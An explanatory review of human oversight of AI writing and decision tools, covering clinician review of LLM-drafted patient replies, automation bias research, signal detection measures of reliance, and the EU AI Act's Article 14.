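# Keeping Human Judgment in AI Writing and Decision Tools: Visible Edits, Automation Bias and Interface Design

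## What it means for a person to keep the judgment

AI systems now draft letters and news stories, propose diagnoses and carry out tasks on a computer. When the work matters, organisations usually expect a person to check the result and answer for it. This arrangement is commonly called *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must review, change or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Researchers in medicine, law and human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) have been asking when such a check works and when it is a formality. The answer depends a good deal on the design of the screen, because a reviewer can only weigh what the software shows, when it shows it.

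### A drafted reply to a patient

A patient writes to her eye hospital to ask when she can wash her hair after cataract surgery. The hospital's software passes the message to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which drafts a reply before the doctor opens the message. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial of such drafts at Stanford in the summer of 2023. The draft appeared in the health record with the patient's message, and the clinician could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply". The doctor can therefore send the draft unchanged, edit it or discard it. This is the *point of intervention*, where the person can still accept, change or stop what the system proposes. Once the doctor sends the reply, the patient may act on it.

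The hair-washing question comes from *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), a study in which nine ophthalmologists in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from a draft by GPT-4o. One draft advised waiting a week before a "head bath". The doctor who read it would have said two weeks, but left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

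Other drafts in the study were plainly wrong. One told patients that no needle goes into the eye during the operation, which is false, and a doctor corrected it. Had he sent it, he would have made a *commission error*, which means acting on a wrong suggestion. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the patient had added in her last line that the eye had begun to ache, and the draft dealt only with her hair. A doctor could check every sentence in the draft, find them all true, and still send a bad reply. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, notes that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

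The week-or-two-weeks case is harder to classify. If two weeks is right, the doctor let an error through, but if either answer is defensible, he only gave up a preference. That is a smaller loss, though perhaps not a trivial one when every patient of every doctor gets the same default. Counting errors requires a standard for what is correct, and doctors do not always agree on one.

In all of these cases the doctor had full power to decide. To say that she also judged the draft means that she compared it with what she knows about the patient and the medicine, and that she would have changed it if the two had disagreed. A hospital can guarantee the power to decide by providing an edit box, but that doesn't guarantee judgment, and the hospital's records are poor evidence of whether any took place.

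The most common figure in this literature is the share of drafts that clinicians use. Garcia and colleagues found a mean of 20% per clinician across 162 clinicians at Stanford. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found 19.4% in the audit logs of 75 professionals at a New York health system. The Stanford figure counts clicks on "start with draft", which record where a reply began, so it doesn't show that clinicians rejected the other drafts on their merits. At a Dutch hospital, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 919 replies by 100 clinicians. They started from the draft 58% of the time, but fewer than half of those replies kept more than a tenth of the suggested text. A clinician can click on a draft and then rewrite nearly all of it, or read a draft and use its advice in a reply that starts from a blank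 page.

Written assurances of review are no better. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft about a patient's knee and elbow that ends with a notice that part of the message was generated automatically and "was reviewed and edited by" a named person. Because the notice was part of the draft, it would have gone out, and been false, if the physician had sent the text unchanged.

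In the survey behind *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used generative AI for documentation reported reviewing 70% of its output line by line on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. According to the paper, experienced users may be checking the passages where mistakes tend to occur and skimming the rest, which would be a sensible use of their time, or they may have grown complacent, and the survey data cannot distinguish between the two.

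Light editing is not always a bad sign either. When Sharma and colleagues gave doctors editable drafts, the doctors changed only 34 of 144. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated the answers that began from a draft as more accurate, more complete and less likely to do harm than those written from scratch. If most drafts are good, leaving most of them alone is correct. But an unchanged draft looks the same whether the doctor read it carefully and agreed with it or did not read it at all.

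### Which decisions writers want to keep

The ophthalmologists found writing from scratch the most tiring way to answer, and few of them would mind giving it up. People who write for a living have more at stake in drafting. For *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 science journalists, all current or former freelancers, about pitches, the short proposals freelancers use to sell story ideas to editors. They showed each journalist mock-ups of four AI tools. One was an open chat assistant, and another broke the pitch into steps, such as refining the opening or planning the reporting. Pitch Critic flagged problems of accuracy, clarity and bias in text the journalist had already written, and Pitch Suggest produced a whole draft from the journalist's past work and interests.

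Nishal and colleagues separate control over decisions from control over execution in their analysis of the journalists' answers. The journalists readily gave up some of the execution, letting software search for outlets that were taking pitches, possible interviewees, datasets and earlier coverage of the same story, provided they chose what to use. They also welcomed criticism that they could accept or dismiss item by item. Half ranked Pitch Critic first. Five preferred Pitch Suggest and said this was for its information gathering rather than its drafts.

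The journalists wanted to keep choosing the story's central idea and writing the text themselves. They often mentioned pride in a personal style, but they had other reasons too. One said that "the thinking is in the write of the first draft", so a writer who skips the draft loses some of the understanding. The same journalist feared that an angle suggested early by a machine would crowd out alternatives because it would seem like the correct answer. Another thought that checking a generated pitch against the underlying study would be "way harder" than reading the study and writing a pitch from scratch. If that is right, a tool that writes the pitch and leaves the journalist to check it makes her job more difficult.

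What the journalists would hand over to AI depended on the person and the situation. Some would accept a generated draft when they were exhausted, or for a routine story based on a press release, and those early in their careers were more drawn to the time saved. One enjoyed matching a story to an outlet, which most of the others called busywork. Some who wanted help finding sources asked for types of expert rather than names, because a list of names might put white men first and they wanted to choose the people themselves.

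The participants stated preferences about mock-ups, and none of them used a working tool against a deadline. Freelancers also have to prove their skill with each pitch, so they probably guard their drafting more closely than staff reporters would. Still, the interviews complicate the doctor's case. If part of a person's judgment forms while she writes, a reviewer who starts from a finished draft may never form that part, even if she can edit the draft.

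The ophthalmologists' results count against applying this everywhere. Colleagues rated the answers they wrote from scratch worse than the drafts they edited, and the answers from scratch were shorter, averaging about 90 characters against 335. One doctor said that when writing alone she kept wondering what she had forgotten. A draft can serve as a checklist when a question has a known answer, such as whether a patient may eat before surgery, but the angle of a story has no known answer. Even in medicine, though, the drafts missed differences between patients. One doctor pointed out that a rural patient who asks about swimming may mean in a borewell and a city patient in a pool, so the right advice differs, but the drafts were the same for everybody. The blind ratings could hardly have picked this up, because the questions came from a chatbot's general users, not from patients the doctors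 knew.

### Counting good and bad judgments

Telling whether a reviewer is exercising judgment requires looking at many decisions, including some on wrong output. *Overreliance* is accepting output that is wrong, measured as the share of wrong outputs accepted. *Underreliance* is rejecting output that is right, measured as the share of right outputs rejected. Both cause problems. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) makes the same point about patient messages: sending poor passages unedited is irresponsible, while drafts that need heavy editing add to the workload they were meant to reduce.

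In a hypothetical batch of 100 drafts, 20 contain an error. Reviewer A catches 8 of the errors and wrongly rejects 4 of the good drafts. Reviewer B, who has been warned that the system makes mistakes, catches 12 errors in a similar batch and wrongly rejects 20 good drafts.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (warned) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Good drafts rejected, of 80 | 4 | 20 |
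| Overreliance | 60% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 25% |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 84 | 72 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 0.93 |

The warning was not a success by the measure in the bottom row, although a researcher who counted only caught errors would call it one. That measure comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with problems like spotting aircraft on a radar screen. The theory treats each draft as producing some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects the draft if the suspicion rises above a *threshold*. Wrong drafts produce more suspicion on average, but some good drafts produce more than some wrong ones. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong drafts and for good ones, while the threshold sets the reviewer's general tendency to reject.

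To calculate sensitivity, call it a hit when the reviewer rejects or corrects a wrong draft, and a false alarm when she rejects a good one. The hit rate is then one minus overreliance, and the false alarm rate is the same thing as underreliance. The formula is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of one half gives zero, and smaller proportions give negative numbers. Reviewer A has a hit rate of 8/20, or 0.40, and a false alarm rate of 4/80, or 0.05:

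$$d'_A = z(0.40) - z(0.05) = -0.253 + 1.645 \approx 1.39$$

For Reviewer B the rates are 0.60 and 0.25:

$$d'_B = z(0.60) - z(0.25) = 0.253 + 0.674 \approx 0.93$$

A reviewer who rejected drafts by tossing a coin would score zero. B catches more errors than A but is worse at telling wrong drafts from good ones. The warning mostly lowered the threshold for rejecting a draft. The usual measure of this threshold is minus one half of the sum of the two *z* values. Zero is neutral, and a higher number means more reluctance to reject. The threshold falls from 0.95 for A to 0.21 for B.

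If A had been suspicious enough to reject 20 good drafts, as B did, A would have caught about 15 of the 20 errors, where B caught 12. A could also have matched B's 12 catches while rejecting only about 10 good drafts, roughly half as many as B.

Reviewer B catches 4 more errors than Reviewer A but also rejects 16 more good drafts, so B is the better choice for a hospital if a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection. That may well be true of advice about fasting before surgery, but it surely isn't true of a thank-you note. The table's row of right decisions is a poor guide to this choice because it counts both mistakes equally. Someone who approved all 100 drafts without reading them would get 80 right and score higher than Reviewer B.

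An error in one draft out of five is not a far-fetched assumption. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an automated checker over 1,570 drafts from Stanford's message system, and it flagged 307. They also show what a real gain in sensitivity looks like, in their case for a machine. They compared a basic version of the checker with one that could also see how clinicians had answered similar messages in the past, taking a physician's labels on 100 messages as the truth. At the level of broad error categories, the extra context raised the hit rate from 57.5% to 64.4% and lowered the false alarm rate from 11.2% to 7.5%. More errors caught, fewer false alarms: no shift of threshold can do that. (Medical papers, this one included, use the word "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone. Here it always means d′.)

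Two reviewers with 100 drafts each would not be enough to establish a difference like the one in the table. With only 20 errors apiece, the uncertainty in the gap between their scores is about as large as the gap. Experiments need many reviewers or many errors, and they need to report both the share of errors caught and the share of good drafts rejected. If a study reports only the errors caught, readers can't tell whether people judged better or just rejected more drafts.

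### What European law asks of the reviewer and the designer

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text consolidated as of 27 July 2026, first requires these systems to be designed with "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The company that makes the system (the provider) must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to carry out.

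Under the article, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The Act uses the psychological term for this, *automation bias*, which means following an automated system's output with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

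None of this binds anyone yet. Because standards and national authorities were running late, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A tool that drafts messages to patients is not high-risk merely because a hospital uses it.

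Much of the article concerns a person's power to decide, such as the override and the stop button, which ensure that she *can* intervene. Only the requirement of effective oversight and the clause on automation bias begin to address whether she actually exercises judgment, and the clause requires only awareness of the bias. A reviewer may be fully aware of it and still approve 12 wrong drafts out of 20.

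Ben Green, who studies government uses of algorithms, had already criticized rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they assume people can notice an algorithm's mistakes and override it at the right moments, when experimental evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. Green also argued that the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system it could not defend on its merits. When something goes wrong, the official who clicked "approve" takes the blame, which shields the people who bought and built the system. On this view, a weak check can be worse than none, because without it someone might have refused the system. Johannes Walter of the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research makes a similar complaint in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight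 needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

The claim that reviewers cannot do the job is too strong as a general rule. *For the record* cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a person correcting a transcript can check it against what was said, while an official looking at a stranger's risk score has very little to check it against. The official's position is much closer to the cases Green had in mind. The doctor reviewing her drafted reply is somewhere in between, and her task is more like correcting a transcript when she knows the patient.

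One reply to Green is that the law can place duties on designers as well as reviewers. If people miss errors because the screen hides them or makes correcting them a chore, the law can require whoever built the screen to fix it. Article 14 goes some way in this direction by starting with the interface. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, doubts that it goes far enough. It argues that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, that a duty to enable "awareness" is hard to enforce, and that the focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes. Deployers often control the context. In the New York health system, the software drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that nobody answered. This gave clinicians more to look through, and a better edit box would not have changed that.

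Duties on designers can address Green's criticism about what reviewers are able to do, provided that somebody tests the result. They do less to address the criticism about legitimacy, because a well-designed review screen can also make a system that no one should be using look respectable. Green's proposal addresses both. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would then have a say. The requirement for evidence carries over easily to a hospital. The vendor of a drafting tool could run a trial with *seeded errors*, mistakes deliberately added to the output, and report how many of them clinicians caught and how many good drafts they rejected, although Article 14 doesn't require vendors to report either number.

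## Automation bias: why reviewers accept wrong output

Psychologists have tested reviewers with deliberate errors since the 1990s, and pilots were among the first. By then, computers had taken over much of the work of monitoring engines and planning routes, largely to reduce human error. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suspected that the computers were also causing a new kind of error, and they called the tendency behind it automation bias.

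### From the cockpit to the clinic

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes missed an event or reported a false one. They described automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot who takes this mental shortcut relies on the computer's message without checking the gauges.

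Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, which suggests that requiring a signature may not make reviewers read more carefully. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that the simulator had never displayed. People's reports of their own checking may therefore be unreliable, including those in the survey where clinicians said they checked 70% of AI-written notes line by line.

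Pilots also miss things without a computer's help, so errors in an automated cockpit do not by themselves show that the automation caused them. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people working with and without an automated aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an on-screen aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Over 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, stayed silent about six real events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

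Skitka's averages allow a breakdown of where the aid helped and where it hurt. (The differences come from the unrounded figures.)

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Missed a real event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

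Students working without the aid caught 97% of the six events it missed, compared with 59% for students using it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about two times in three. They still did better overall than students without the aid, because it was usually right. On average, a correct prompt raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, and a failure lowered it by about 52. For these students, an aid that failed on more than one event in five would therefore have done net harm. This assumes they would have treated a less reliable aid the same way, which is doubtful.

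To test whether a second person reduces errors, Skitka divided 144 students into crews, half with one member and half with two. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the people working alone. This result is weak evidence about the European rule that two people must separately confirm a facial recognition match, because Skitka's pairs monitored the same flight together and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve.

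Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, connected this work to older research on complacency, the tendency of operators to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails. They argued that complacency and automation bias both come from how people distribute their attention. Experts and novices both made these errors, as did teams and individuals, and the two concluded that training and instructions do not prevent them. Skitka's second experiment is a partial exception. Students who were told beforehand about the two kinds of error followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, against 3.8 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

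Two years later, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt applied the idea to medicine in *Automation bias* (2012), a review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. Pooling clinical results, they estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so doctors who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong. They also recommended a stricter measure, the rate of *negative consultations*, in which a clinician starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to it. That rate was between 6% and 11% in the studies they reviewed.

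Researchers disagree about what counts as automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, defines it as relying on an AI aid more than its reliability warrants. A pilot who ignores the gauges because the computer is nearly perfect may be behaving correctly under that definition, but under Mosier and Skitka's she is already biased and has just been lucky. The difference matters for a hospital deciding whether its doctors check too little, because checking rarely could be a fault or a reasonable response to good drafts.

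### How a wrong suggestion gets through

In the earlier example, the draft deals only with hair-washing, though the patient also mentioned an aching eye. The draft presents the message as one about washing, which affects the doctor's attention before she begins to evaluate the reply. She may then read the patient's message, but only to confirm that the draft answers it. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that people can look straight at relevant information and still fail to take it in, so she may miss the ache even if she opens the original message.

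Checking also takes effort. Suppose one draft in 50 contains an error and a careful two-minute check catches half of them. The doctor will do 100 checks, more than three hours of work, for each error she catches. That might be a good use of her time for instructions about fasting before surgery, but it probably isn't for instructions about hair-washing. She has to decide which kind of message she has before checking it.

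Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi saw people save effort in this way in an experiment on prescribing. Participants spent a smaller share of their time viewing the information needed to verify a prescription when they had decision-support software than when they did not. When the software was wrong, the participants who checked less made more errors.

Doctors can more easily skip the check when they assume the tool is competent, and they have reason to assume it, since the draft is fluent and medically informed and most earlier ones were fine. In Skitka's first experiment, students' belief that the aid made them more accurate had a correlation of 0.59 with how many of its wrong instructions they followed. The correlation was 0.66 for the feeling that the aid had taken over some of the responsibility. These figures come from 39 students who answered a questionnaire after the task, so they can't establish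 whether the belief or the compliance came first. Each could plausibly reinforce the other, because a doctor who sends a reply usually hears nothing more about it, and that feels like confirmation even when the reply was wrong.

A reviewer who forms her own view can still end up too close to the machine's. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the pull of a number or opinion on later judgments. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 28 pathology experts, most of them with over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they did it again with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In the formula that best predicted their final answers, an expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

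Suppose a pathologist originally said 20%, correctly, and the AI says 40%. Leaving aside the formula's constant term, her new estimate would be about

$$0.55 \times 20 + 0.44 \times 40 = 28.6$$

Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. If a sample has too few, the test can miss a mutation the tumour has (a false negative). Her compromise between her own estimate and the AI's falls on the wrong side of the 25% threshold. Counting accepted and rejected suggestions would miss this error, because she neither accepted nor rejected the AI's figure.

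### Whether the reviewer has to be busy

The students in Skitka's experiment also had to track a constantly moving target with a joystick. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, and for a long time most researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) thought automation bias, too, occurred only when people were multitasking. If they were right, a hospital could largely prevent automation bias by giving doctors a quiet half hour for their messages.

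In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence and found the bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis where the advice was hard to verify. They suggested that the common factor is cognitive load, the amount a person has to hold and process in mind at once, and that a difficult check can raise it without a second task. However, few of the studies they reviewed tested the bias statistically against a control condition, and the studies reported it inconsistently.

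Later experiments have not settled whether task demands and time pressure increase automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a test in which some prescribers faced interruptions and some had more complex prescriptions. Participants missed errors that the software failed to flag and acted on alerts that were wrong, but neither interruptions nor complexity made a difference. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Wrong AI estimates overturned right answers 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. The weight of the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48. With only 19 cases on each side, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in frequency.

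Most of these findings make sense if people check when it seems worth the effort at that moment. A second task leaves the reviewer less time to check, and a hard diagnosis takes more effort to check because there is no quick way to verify it. The prescribing result is harder to explain this way, since more complex prescriptions should have been harder to check. Perhaps the extra complexity did not affect the fact participants had to look up. The single-task findings are still evidence against relying on the quiet half hour. A doctor with only one draft to review and no interruptions can still approve it without judging it, particularly when she would have to open the patient's surgical record to verify it.

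### Excess trust or a mental shortcut

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two accounts of what causes the bias. On the overtrust account, people follow wrong output because they think the system is better than it is. On the cognitive heuristic account, they follow it because that is easier than thinking the problem through. Better information about the system should cure overtrust, but it may do nothing for a reviewer who already knows the system makes mistakes and follows it to save effort.

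Skitka's results are a problem for a simple version of the overtrust account. The aid correctly announced 94% of events. The students underrated it, guessing 81% on average, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

In three further experiments, Skitka tested what people do when they have the contrary evidence in front of them. In one, 70 students imagined they were flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. The students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

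Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges, not because they had looked and preferred the computer. This favours the shortcut account. However, the emergencies were imaginary, checking carried no penalty, and the experimenter told the students exactly how reliable each source was. A doctor reviewing a draft isn't told how reliable it is, or how reliable her own memory is.

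In the reactor and car scenarios, students also leaned toward action when one source indicated a need for it and the other indicated that all was well, a pattern that neither account explains. In the reactor study, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. Some of the commission errors in automation research may therefore reflect a preference for acting when an alarm sounds, regardless of its source.

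Skitka's questionnaire could have tested the overtrust account more directly, but the report's table of correlations and its text are inconsistent. According to the table's labels, students who thought the aid's bad instructions were more frequent followed fewer of them, as overtrust predicts. The text describes the opposite relationship.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of AI, allows for both causes. People may overlook signs of an error, or they may consider the system better than their own judgment. The report describes the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. The two explanations may conflict less than they seem to, because a person needs some trust in the system to take the shortcut. Skitka's students evidently had enough trust when they believed the aid was right four times out of five.

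Which account is right affects what a designer should build. If reviewers trust the system too much, telling them its error rate should help. If they are saving effort, the contrary evidence has to be on the same screen as the suggestion, where seeing it takes no extra work. Skitka's scenarios support the second approach, at least when contrary evidence exists and the software can find it. For example, a screen could show the patient's line about the ache next to the draft. This may not be enough, though, because the pathologists had the tissue image in front of them the whole time.

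### What wrong suggestions do to doctors

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

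Experience helped, but the experts still got fewer than half of the images right after a wrong suggestion. The inexperienced group's gap of 60 percentage points is the difference between their accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, so it includes any help that the right ones gave. If these radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly without AI, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20.

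In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They randomly assigned some of the physicians to work through cases in which half of the AI's recommendations contained deliberate errors, while the others saw error-free recommendations. The group that saw the errors scored 14.0 percentage points lower. The training was longer than most employers will provide to satisfy Article 14's clause on awareness, yet it did not make these physicians immune to automation bias. The trial can't show whether the training helped at all, because it had no comparison group of physicians without it.

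Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest, so they did not need to seed errors. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with it. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 negative consultations are 7% of the 560 estimates, within the range that Goddard and colleagues found.

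The experts' estimates nevertheless moved closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But when it came to deciding which samples had enough tumour cells to sequence, agreeing with the AI did slightly more harm than good. The round with the AI always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Estimates of tumour cells also vary a good deal from one attempt to the next, so some experts would surely have crossed the threshold for sequencing in both directions without any AI. A control group that made the estimates twice unaided would have shown how many. The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't a rate of overreliance.

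*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) reports the experiment on written drafts that is closest to the eye doctor's situation. Twenty primary care physicians answered 18 simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

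An unedited bad draft in this experiment cannot mean that the doctor read it and rightly agreed, as an unedited draft in hospital records could. The figure is also a minimum for the errors that reached the imaginary patients, because a physician could soften the greeting and leave the mistake in. But it covers only the four bad drafts. Without a matching figure for how often the physicians rejected or spoiled the 14 good ones, nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′).

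RMIT Vietnam's *Living safely with AI*, a university article for general readers, describes what appears to be this experiment and attributes the failures to overtrust. The share of unedited drafts isn't enough to show overtrust, because a physician who distrusts the software but has 17 more messages to answer would also send drafts unedited.

All of these studies contain many more errors than a good tool would make. In the mammography experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions after the first ten were wrong (30%), as were half of the recommendations in Qazi's trial and 22% of the drafts in Biro's. Experimenters include this many because with one error in 100 they would need thousands of cases to learn anything. But the drop in scores therefore doesn't measure the damage the tool would do in use. If each wrong recommendation in Qazi's trial did the same harm, it lowered the score on that case by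 about 28 points. A tool that was wrong in one case out of 20 would then lower the average by 1.4 points compared with a perfect one.

That calculation assumes that people respond to rare errors as they do to common ones, but they may well do worse with rare ones. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for objects in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. If reviewing AI output works similarly, seeded trials overstate the total damage from errors and understate the chance that any one error gets through. Errors in drafted replies may be closer in frequency to those in the seeded trials than to one in 100. The automated checker at Stanford flagged about a fifth of the drafts it examined, close to the proportion of bad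 drafts in Biro's study, although some flags were false alarms.

The volunteers also knew that they were in a study and that no patient would act on their answers, which could have made them more or less careful. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems fair about the size of the effect, but there is much less doubt that it exists, since pilots, students, radiologists and family doctors have all shown it.

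### Good advice that people reject

People also turn down advice they should take. *Believing or doubting*, an article from CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes research on two opposite reflexes, accepting an algorithm's output and rejecting it. The AI Act mentions only the first. The best-known demonstration of the second is *Algorithm aversion*, by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015). Participants chose whether to bet on a forecasting algorithm or a human forecaster, and some watched the algorithm at work first. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

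Research on advice in general points the same way. Psychologists measure the *weight of advice* by dividing how far a person moves toward the advice by how far she could have moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If zero means ignoring the advice and one means adopting it, people typically score about 0.3, according to the studies that Rosbach and colleagues review. A score of 0.5 would usually be sensible when the advice is honest and independent of their own view, because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel some of the error in each.

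Rosbach's 28 pathologists scored 0.51 on a closely related measure, which complicates the earlier finding. Rosbach and colleagues call the pathologists' movement toward the AI anchoring bias, but it almost exactly matches the averaging rule. Failing to tell good advice from bad would count against them. They gave the AI less weight when its estimate was worse than their own, though they could not disregard it altogether. They also seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first answer, whether or not the AI was right.

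Rejecting good advice does a lot of harm when the adviser is better than the reviewer. Sánchez discusses a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Aversion to the model's advice may explain some of this gap, but so may the way the physicians put their questions, since the researchers wrote the prompt themselves in the model-only condition.

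*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a human made the result worse. Combinations also tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions, such as classifying an image, and had better results on creative tasks, such as writing a text. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI systems have improved a great deal since then and people have not, so there are probably more tasks now where the human's changes lower accuracy.

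The hypothetical Reviewer A shows how this happens without anyone becoming less skilled. She catches 40% of wrong drafts and rejects 5% of good ones. With 20 errors in 100 drafts, she raises the number of right decisions from 80 to 84. If the vendor improves the software so that only 5 drafts in 100 are wrong, she catches 2 errors and rejects about 5 good drafts. About 92 decisions are then right, compared with 95 if she had approved everything. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her review does more harm than good once the error rate falls below about 11%.

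Review is worth keeping at much lower error rates when a missed error does far more harm than a needless rejection. Large trials in breast screening show that people and AI can work well together. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard reading by two radiologists, and had 44% fewer images to read. The trial had no AI-only group, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists did better than the software would have done alone.

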